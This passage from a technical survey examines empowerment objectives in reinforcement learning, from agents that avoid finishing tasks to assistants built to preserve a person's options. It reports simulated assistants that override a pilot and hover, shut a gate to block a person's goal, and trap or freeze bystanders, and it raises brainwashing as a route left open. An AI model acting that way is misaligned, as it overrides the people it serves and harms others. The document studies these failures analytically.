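One grid experiment shows how much maximising control can differ from completing a task. Moves went as intended only 20% of the time. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. When only control counted, the middle of each room and the doorway between them had the highest values. The goal had a low value, like the corners and a dead end, because reaching it ended the episode. When only the task counted, values were highest near the goal. These values show which positions each objective favours, but not how often an agent would reach the goal.

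Leibfried and colleagues also tested both variants on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs per task. They set α to 10 and β to 0.1 after trials on two of the tasks. Both variants learned faster at first than three standard methods on all three pendulum tasks. The first variant also improved early learning for a four-legged robot, and the second did so for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end, the first variant outperformed two of the standard methods on every task except the hopper, but it did not consistently beat the third, soft actor-critic. Adding the second variant's bonus to soft actor-critic did not always help.

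These robots earned reward for balancing or moving forward, so their tasks had no end point that they could fail to reach. The experiments support control as an aid to early learning, but they don't test whether it prevents completion. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that future work vary the balance between reward and control during training, which they hope will improve final performance.

### Withdrawing the bonus

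The simplest schedule starts with a control bonus and reduces it to zero, which leaves the task as the only objective. In the earlier example, the robot is beside an absorbing goal worth 100, γ is 0.99 and the bonus is 2.32β per step. Staying out for ever is worth 232β, so entering becomes the better choice once β falls below about 0.43.

This makes finishing optimal, but the agent still has to learn to finish. If it avoided G throughout early training, it may never have collected the reward of 100, and removing the bonus won't by itself lead it to that reward. The designer has to keep the agent exploring after the bonus is gone.

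The bonus should also fade from one training episode to the next, not within an episode. Suppose instead that it started at 2.32 in every episode and shrank by 5% per step. Waiting one more step delays the goal reward, which reduces its discounted value by (1 − γ) × 100, or 1. The robot would therefore wait 17 steps, until the bonus fell below 1, before entering. It would do this in every episode, however long it had trained.

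The closest experiments add a control bonus to a rare task reward but never remove the bonus. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, used small grid worlds in which the agent earned a reward of 1 only when it completed the task. The control bonus measured how much knowing the agent's action improved a prediction of the next observation, much like Song and colleagues' estimate. Massari and colleagues compared it with a novelty bonus for observations that a network compressed poorly.

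The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, before an agent first averaged a reward of 1 over eight episodes. Each agent had ten runs, and a run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

| Task | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Control bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
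| Fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The control bonus made a large difference in the first task and a small one in the third. In the second, the difference was well within what chance could produce. In all three, success ended the episode and therefore the bonus, but these agents still learned to complete the tasks.

Rasheed and colleagues had a robot move a can to a waste bin in a 10 × 10 grid, with a penalty of 1 per step. The robot could push the can, or first fetch a "picker", a tool for carrying it. The best solution used the picker and took 15 steps. Without a bonus, the robot needed 37,438 training episodes on average to get close to this solution. A bonus for five-step empowerment over everything in the grid reduced this to 31,003, and a bonus for six-step control over the can alone reduced it to 28,841.

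In a second grid, the robot started with a tool in hand. A bonus for control over the can reduced training from 15,555 to 11,672 episodes when the robot held the picker, and from 52,872 to 37,658 when it held a broom, which could only push the can.

These robots probably finished because the bonus was small. The highest five-step empowerment in the layout that Rasheed and colleagues mapped was 7 bits, and its weight was 0.09. The robot could therefore gain at most 0.63 per step there, while each step carried a penalty of 1. The bonus was large enough to draw the robot to the tool but too small to make waiting worthwhile. Even so, Rasheed and colleagues suspect that empowerment over the whole grid made the last part of the task harder to learn, because the bin was in a place with few options.

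One method does change its weights during training, but it increases the weight on control. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, trained simulated robot arms to lift objects. An untrained arm mostly moves through empty space, so it produces almost no data for estimating its control over an object. They therefore began with a curiosity bonus for events the agent predicted badly, then shifted the weight to empowerment once the arm was disturbing the object. They counted only control over the object, because the arm could otherwise have earned the empowerment reward by moving itself.

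A one-armed robot learned almost nothing in any of its three lifting tasks without a bonus. It learned faster with an empowerment bonus than with either of two curiosity methods. The agent trained with empowerment was also the only one that learned to pick up a cylinder from above without first knocking it over.

In a harder task, the arm had to bring an object to a target that was on the table half of the time and in the air the other half. Dai and colleagues compared their method with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating wherever the object ended up as the goal. Hindsight experience replay learned faster at first, but its success rate settled at about 50%, because an arm that can only push an object succeeds only when the target is on the table. None of its ten runs reached 60%, while three of the ten runs with empowerment ended at about 100%. Seeking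 control is largely compatible with this task, because an arm holding an object at its target can still move it.

A designer could also use two separate stages, in which the agent first maximises control and then pursues the task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes such an experiment, in which an agent develops motor skills through exploration before it pursues goals, but reports no results.

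### Paying for changes in control

The bonus can also stay in place permanently without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number called its potential and pays the agent the discounted change in potential at each step. With empowerment as the potential, the payment for moving from s to s′ is

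β[γE(s′) − E(s)]

The second step's payment, discounted by γ, contains −γE(s′), which cancels the γE(s′) from the first. The same cancellation happens at every later step. After n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the total is

β[γⁿE(sₙ) − E(s₀)]

If the potential is zero when the task ends, an agent that finishes collects −βE(s₀) in total. An agent that never finishes collects the same amount, because γⁿ shrinks to zero. Policies that start from the same state therefore differ only in the task reward they collect.

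For the robot beside the goal worth 100, with γ at 0.99 and β at 1, the returns are as follows.

| The robot's behaviour | Return with a control bonus on every step | Return with payment for changes in control |
|---|---|---|
| Enters now | 100 | 97.7 |
| Waits ten steps, then enters | 113 | 88.1 |
| Never enters | 232 | −2.3 |

In the last column, entering now returns exactly 100 more than never entering, which is the task reward. Doubling β would lower all three returns by another 2.3, so the differences between them would stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward based on the agent's moves preserves the best policies in every world and for every task.

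The potential has to be zero when the episode ends. Suppose a building has two exits and leaving by either ends the episode. The correct exit gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of zero, while the wrong one gives no reward but has a potential of 3 bits. The robot receives 0.99 × 3, or 2.97, for leaving by the wrong exit, and the episode ends before a later step can subtract it. A time limit creates the same problem. If the software stops the robot outside G after 50 steps and doesn't set the potential to zero, the robot keeps 1.40 that should have been subtracted, so it gets more reward by staying outside than by entering a goal worth less than that.

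The design also removes any lasting preference for control. If two routes to the goal are equally long and one is much more open, the robot has no reason to prefer the open one. Control affects only how the robot learns. In the tunnel grid, with two-step empowerment as the potential, stepping from M into the tunnel subtracts 0.68 from the reward and stepping back out adds 0.62. A robot that hasn't yet found G will therefore tend to avoid the tunnel at first, although going through it is still the best policy.

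*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests a related reward that isn't based on empowerment. The agent has four "needs", for viewing, picking up, dropping and toggling objects, which can grow over time and shrink when the agent does these things. A weighted sum of the squared needs makes up a "drive", and the agent's reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Rises and falls largely cancel, so the total reward is limited however long the agent continues. If each need starts at 0.5 and has a weight of 0.5, the total is always between −1.5 and 0.5. Without discounting, a goal worth more than 2 would then always be worth reaching. This guarantee is weaker than the one from potential-based rewards, because the total still depends on the needs at the end. The agent could therefore give up a smaller goal to finish with lower needs. It could also collect the maximum of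 0.5 at once if it found a way to reset its needs to zero.

### Setting a minimum

A designer who wants the agent to stay in control at all times could make empowerment a constraint instead of a reward. The agent would maximise its task return but never enter a state with empowerment below a chosen level.

Two-step empowerment is 3.46 bits at M, then 2.81, 2.32 and 2.00 in the three tunnel cells, and 0 in G. With a minimum of 3 bits, the robot can go no further than M. With a minimum of 2 bits, it can reach the cell next to G. Any minimum above zero keeps it out of G, however large the reward there, because the minimum applies regardless of reward. The robot might not even approach the tunnel, because it can't reach G, the only cell without a penalty, and the penalty is the same everywhere else.

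Making G an ordinary dead end would raise its score to 1.58 bits, so a minimum of 1.5 bits would let the robot finish. If G has to stay absorbing, the designer can exempt it from the rule. The robot can then finish if every other cell on at least one route meets the minimum, which in this grid can be at most 2 bits.

Requiring a minimum average empowerment delays the robot instead. Suppose the robot beside the goal must average 1 bit of empowerment per step, with later steps discounted by a γ of 0.99. It has 2.32 bits while it waits and none after it enters G, so it can meet the requirement by waiting 57 steps before entering. If the average is taken over an unlimited future without discounting, the robot can never enter, because its average would then be zero however long it had waited.

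Reversing the condition means that the agent maximises control but must reach G within 20 steps on average. This ensures that it eventually reaches G, since even a small chance of never arriving would make the average infinite. From C, for example, the robot can stay in the room for 14 steps and then take the six-step route.

Requiring a minimum discounted return doesn't give this protection. At γ = 0.9, the return is about −4.7 if the robot goes straight to G and −10 if it stays at C forever. If its average return must be at least −8, the robot can go straight to G in 38% of its runs and stay at C forever in the rest.

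### The task first

Another design gives the task strict priority. The agent finds every policy with the highest possible task return and then chooses the one that gives it the most control. It never gives up task reward to gain control, so it reaches the goal if all the highest-return policies do.

From C, the only shortest route to G is a straight line, so control doesn't affect the robot's choice of route. From the top left corner of the room, there are 15 shortest routes, each ten steps long, which differ only in the six steps to M. Over these six steps, two-step empowerment averages 3.06 bits on the route along the top and right-hand walls, and 3.48 bits on the routes where it is highest, which move away from the walls early and cross the middle of the room. The robot takes one of these and still reaches G in ten steps.

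The task reward has to penalise delay. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching G, with no discounting and no step penalty. Arriving after ten steps then earns the same reward as arriving after a thousand, so the choice between them depends only on control. Waiting one more step always adds control, so the robot never goes.

Exact ties are also rare outside small grids. An agent that learns its returns from experience will estimate slightly different values for equally good routes, so the tie-break never applies. The designer can treat nearly equal returns as ties, but the margin must be smaller than the difference between finishing and never finishing, which is 5.3 from C with γ at 0.9. The designer can instead use a weighted sum with a very small weight on control, but how small it has to be depends on the world.

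### Control over how the task is done

In the tunnel, finishing conflicts with having options because the options are all places other than G. But an agent can also have options in how it completes a task. *Empowered Skills* (Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea. A robot that always returns a table tennis ball the same way is easy to beat, so the method rewards both good play and a variety of outcomes, such as where the ball lands and how fast it travels. In simulated table tennis and a simpler reaching task, it learned a range of solutions instead of just one.

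Rewarding variety can lower a table tennis robot's success rate, even though the robot can't delay a stroke to collect more bonuses. Suppose it can reliably return the ball to any of eight areas of the table, or choose to miss. If it is rewarded only for variety, it chooses equally among the nine outcomes and misses 11% of the time. If each successful return also earns a reward of 3, and variety is measured in nats with a weight of 1, it misses about 0.6% of the time. If the designer gives no credit for the variety that misses add, the robot has no reason to miss.

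Later work often separates learning skills from using them. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that, like the survival-game agents of Ji and colleagues, learn skills an observer can tell apart. According to the survey, this helps agents adapt quickly to new tasks. An agent could learn skills this way and then choose among them using the task reward alone, so it would no longer have to trade the goal off against control. It would still need to have learned a skill that reaches the goal.

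*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* also proposes summing several rewards for an agent that draws pictures. The sum would include rewards for control, structure within each picture and differences between pictures, minus a penalty for actions so that the agent doesn't keep switching a pixel between black and white. The extra terms don't give the agent a reason to finish, and the paper warns that it might still cycle forever among a limited set of pictures.

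### The designs compared

| Design | What the agent maximises | When it completes the task | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Task reward plus a control bonus on every step | Only if the task outweighs the bonuses lost by finishing | Task reward where control is worth more |
| Fading bonus | The same sum at first, task reward alone by the end | If it keeps exploring and learns the task after the bonus has gone | Any lasting preference for control |
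| Potential-based payments | Task reward plus the discounted change in control | Whenever the best policies for the task alone do | Any lasting preference for control |
| Minimum control | Task return, using only states with enough control | Only if the goal and some route to it meet the minimum | Every goal that falls below the minimum |
| Limit on average arrival time | Control, within the limit | Always, if the limit is achievable | Time, up to the limit |
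| Task first | Control, among the best policies for the task | Whenever all the best policies for the task do | Control that would cost any task reward |
| Empowered skills | Task reward plus variety of outcomes | Usually, if success is worth enough compared with variety | Some successes, if failures add variety |
| Goal-directed empowerment, one step ahead | Control and expected return in the next state | Only above a minimum task weight | Completion, if the weight is too low |

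## Assistants that preserve a person's options

Some researchers want an AI assistant to maximise the empowerment of the person it is helping, rather than its own as in the designs described so far. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants, because someone with more options can pursue more goals. This avoids the risk of inferring the wrong goal.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want door B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

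An assistant that maximises a person's control may stop that person, rather than itself, from completing a goal. Suppose a person is at M in the tunnel grid, on the way to G, and an assistant controls a gate across the tunnel entrance. If the gate stays open, the person's two-step empowerment is 2.81, 2.32 and 2.00 bits in the three tunnel cells, and 0 from then on. If the assistant shuts the gate, the person can't reach G but has an empowerment of 3.17 bits at M. An assistant that maximises the discounted sum of these values shuts the gate, whatever its discount factor.

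To do this, the assistant has to predict that the person will walk into the tunnel. An assistant that considers only the person's present position leaves the gate open, because the tunnel raises the person's empowerment at M from 3.17 to 3.46 bits. In this example, better prediction therefore leads the assistant to obstruct the person.

### Trapped people and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues calculate their assistant's reward by adding two terms. One covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the other is the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. They first tested empowerment in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who always moved towards a goal when possible. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end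 states.

They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 | 100%, 2.6 |
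| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers it from all cells | 90%, 4.4 | 50%, 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Maximises a quicker substitute for empowerment | 99%, 8.8 | 100%, 6.7 |

The inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence about the goal, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant always freed the person, but the person reached the goal later than with an assistant that considered two candidate goals, including the right one. This test favours empowerment because a trapped person needs to get out whatever their goal is.

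The substitute in the last row is the variance of the person's final states when they act at random. It is quick enough to compute while a person is using the system, but it can rank situations wrongly. If someone can reach only the two ends of a line, at −10 and 10, the variance is 100 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach all 21 integers from −10 to 10 equally easily, the variance falls to 37 but their empowerment rises to 4.39 bits.

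Du and colleagues used this substitute in a study where people played a game in which the pilot lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI co-pilot could replace the pilot's command if it rated the command too low. With the empowerment term, the co-pilot learned to stabilise the craft, and pilots succeeded more often. It did not outperform a co-pilot that was given the landing site's location.

When they put too much weight on empowerment, however, the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft can go in more directions from the air than from the ground. Like the robot at the mouth of the tunnel, the pilot stopped short of a goal within reach, but here the cause was the co-pilot's objective.

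### Following the person's lead

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method meant for larger environments. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of the person's effective empowerment over time, and estimates it with neural networks. Song and colleagues later estimated empowerment in a similar way for language-model agents.

In the grid with two blocks, this assistant eventually earned the simulated person about as much reward as Du and colleagues' method did, although it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant moving at random.

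They also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players played the part of the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Variance of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
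| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In two of the kitchens, the variance-based assistant did much worse than a random one, so a poor estimate of someone's control can be worse than no estimate. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant that maximised effective empowerment learned to wait until the person had put an onion in an empty pot, then add one itself. It did this even though another pot was nearly full, because its reward depended on how much the person's actions mattered.

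That works well if the person has chosen the right pot. Cooks also start another dish after serving one, so the game doesn't test what such an assistant does when achieving the person's goal would end their options.

### When more empowerment guarantees more reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between the person's effective empowerment, E, and the reward the person gets, J, which they scale to lie between 0 and 1:

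√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. A person with β at zero chooses at random. Song and colleagues adapted this result for single agents.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a person's present action can't carry more information about the very distant future than about their goal, because the action matters to that future only through what it reveals about the goal. The second shows that people's choices reveal much about their goal only if some actions are clearly better than others, which requires that they can earn a substantial reward.

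The theorem requires a discount factor close to 1, as well as the assumptions behind Song and colleagues' version. The tunnel grid breaks the assumption that every state is reachable, because a person who has entered G can't go anywhere else. J is also an average over many possible goals, not the reward for a particular person's goal.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum for the person's reward. An empowerment of 1 in natural units guarantees a reward of at least 0.27 when β is 10, but only 0.027 when β is 100, so the guarantee is weaker for people who choose well. An assistant could also raise this minimum while lowering the person's actual reward.

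### Leaving decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant misjudged what they wanted. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

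They took programs that a larger language model had written, cut each off at a random point, and had the untrained assistant estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the rest. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, roughly the one they used in simulations, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and stop.

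The connection with empowerment is indirect. An action that anyone could have predicted carries little information, so the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant do it. The method doesn't calculate the programmer's later options or try to preserve them.

In simulations, the model that had written those programs played the programmer on 554 competition problems. On average, it solved nearly three times as many with the assistant trained using the stopping rule as with one trained on the same programs without it. Ellis and colleagues then compared the trained assistant with an untrained one, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, in a study with 18 people. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

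| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Although 61% of participants found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, that result could easily have been due to chance. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about 17 accepted suggestions per participant from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so the trained assistant's advantage was that it wasted less of their attention. The published comparisons don't show whether participants solved more problems.

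This assistant can't stop a programmer from finishing, because the programmer can reject any suggestion and keep typing. The co-pilot in the landing game, however, could override the pilot. Whether an assistant with an empowerment objective can block a person's goal therefore depends partly on what it can do without the person's agreement.

### Harm to other people's control

The experiments above each involved one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. In the paper's grid worlds, the user and the bystander each had a goal to reach, in some worlds after fetching a key. They could stand on the same goal at once, and neither lost reward when the other succeeded.

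They trained assistants to maximise the user's empowerment or one of three similar measures. In three of the worlds, the assistant could either push and pull boxes, only push them, or move any box from a distance. In a fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. In the example grid for each ability, the assistant reduced the bystander's control and reward under all four measures.

In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective didn't include the bystander's options. An assistant that could freeze the bystander used that ability more and more as training went on, because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way.

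Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. The bystander lost control in 106 of them, and in the other four, the goal was in the hallway. All 110 had a narrow passage that the assistant could block, which the effect seems to require. In a later version of the paper, they also tested 400 randomly generated layouts, and the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the setting.

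The later version also gives a condition for the harm. Compare the assistant with some reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Let η be how much more often it takes actions that raise the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense, δ the least the bystander loses each time, and ε the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander is worse off overall if

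ηδ > ε

This simple sum of gains and losses shows what a designer would have to measure. For example, if the assistant takes four more such actions per run and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each, the bystander ends up worse off unless other changes give them at least 2 bits.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost control, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before. Although the two people's goals did not conflict, each person's success depended on whose empowerment the assistant's objective included.

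### Saving options or spending them

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has argued that an AI needs almost no objective beyond human empowerment to serve people well. He reasons that control is useful for most goals, so whatever people want in the distant future, they will be better able to get it if they are alive, knowledgeable and have plenty of resources. A plan that maximises their long-term empowerment is therefore nearly the same as one that maximises their long-term values. An AI could maximise empowerment without learning those values, which are hard to model and may change.

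He concedes that a pure version of this AI would always choose long-term empowerment over something the person wants now. Spending $100 on a good meal, for example, uses up some of the person's options and adds none. This is why he says "almost", and why he would have the AI learn people's short-term wants directly and use empowerment only for the long term.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that such an AI would aim to have people accumulate resources and never spend them. He also points out that people want fun and friendship for their own sake, even if evolution gave them those desires because fun and friendship tend to lead to empowerment. An AI that treated fun and friendship only as means to empowerment would aim for different things than people want for themselves.

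Byrnes also doubts that the formula can tell good ways of empowering someone from bad ones. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday, or brainwashing the person into wanting more power. Either way, the person might be more powerful from Tuesday on. Cannell replies that a very capable AI would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself. That may be true, but the objective doesn't rule out brainwashing, so the person is protected only if brainwashing is less effective.

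Other critics give examples of people who deliberately accept fewer options, such as a tourist in a deep-sea submarine or a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their own method. They note that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that prevents people from having children. One critic raises the case of a person who decides after centuries of life that they want to die. Cannell accepts that an AI maximising only that person's empowerment would never want them to die, but he thinks a fully aligned AI would also prevent suicide, so he counts this in favour of his proposal.

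The critics also cite the co-pilot that hovered instead of landing. Cannell answers that hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing, then landing would keep the most options open. Cannell's answer is right when reaching the goal opens up new options later, as it would for that pilot. But when the goal permanently removes options, a longer horizon makes the assistant more reluctant to help, because the assistant counts more of what the person will lose.

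His proposal to divide the work between short-term wants and long-term empowerment also requires deciding where one ends and the other begins. If the AI starts to rely on empowerment too early, it will preserve options the person wants to use up. If it starts too late, it will still have to learn most of their values. Some of the most important things people want, such as having a child, are long-term but reduce their options.

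### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose measuring a person's power by the goals they could attain. They set out the approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Unlike channel capacity, this measure falls when someone rewires a person's controls so that the person never gets what they want.

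In the 2026 version, a goal is any set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The assistant estimates C(g), the chance that the person would reach goal g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and the social norms they follow. The person's power in bits is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. With ζ at 2, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit. Someone who has a 50% chance of attaining any of four goals has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements, such as that adding a goal the person can't reach must not change the score. If ζ is 1, people choose perfectly and each final outcome is a separate goal, this power is never lower than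 empowerment in a simple one-choice world.

When the assistant combines several people's power, it gives more weight to those who have less. The 2025 paper sets the weights so that no gain to others can make up for removing a person's last choice between two options. An objective like this would discourage the assistant from shutting Yang and colleagues' bystander in a hallway.

The tunnel grid shows whether counting goals removes the conflict with completion. Suppose each of the 29 cells is a possible goal, people take the shortest route, the discount for delay is 0.9 per step and ζ is 2.

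| Person's position | Two-step empowerment (bits) | Power over goals (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| C, centre of the room | 3.70 | 4.09 |
| M, mouth of the tunnel | 3.46 | 3.99 |
| Tunnel cell 3 | 2.00 | 3.38 |
| G, absorbing goal | 0 | 0 |

The person now loses much less power by going through the tunnel, since they can still go back to the room. But G still scores zero, because a person there has attained one goal and can never attain another.

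The assistant now decides once whether to shut the gate for good. It doesn't know which cell the person wants, so it treats all 29 as equally likely. The person walks to the chosen cell and stays there, or waits at M if the gate is in the way. With the simplest settings, the 2026 objective gives the assistant a penalty of 2⁻ᴵ per step, which is 1 when the person has no power and halves with each extra bit. The long-run average penalty is 0.102 per step with the gate open and 0.074 with it shut. The assistant therefore shuts the gate, because the 1-in-29 chance that the person ends up in G outweighs the loss of four possible goals.

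If the person could leave G, the average with the gate open would be 0.071, and the assistant would leave it open. Replacing channel capacity with goals therefore removes some conflicts, but not the one caused by goals that end a person's options. These figures assume that the assistant keeps counting the person's power after they enter G. If the designer stopped the count there, reaching G would also stop the penalties, and the assistant would have a reason to let the person in.

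Heitzig and Potham predict mostly helpful behaviour. They expect the assistant to communicate well, follow orders, accept correction, respect social norms, share resources fairly and protect people and itself from harm. They also expect it to avoid irreversible changes, which helps a person who wants a vase kept intact but not one who wants an omelette, since that requires breaking eggs. They base these predictions on stylised examples and leave tests of the 2026 objective to a companion paper. Their working hypothesis is that an AI can be both safe and useful without learning anyone's actual goals.

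They also expect the assistant to make binding promises. In the 2025 version, the assistant assumes that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't publicly ruled out. It can therefore increase their power by promising, for example, to open a gate whenever they ask. Such a promise would protect a person who wanted to go to G, because the assistant could no longer refuse. But the assistant chooses whether to make it, and the figures for the tunnel grid give it a reason not to promise to open that gate, so the designer would have to require the promise.
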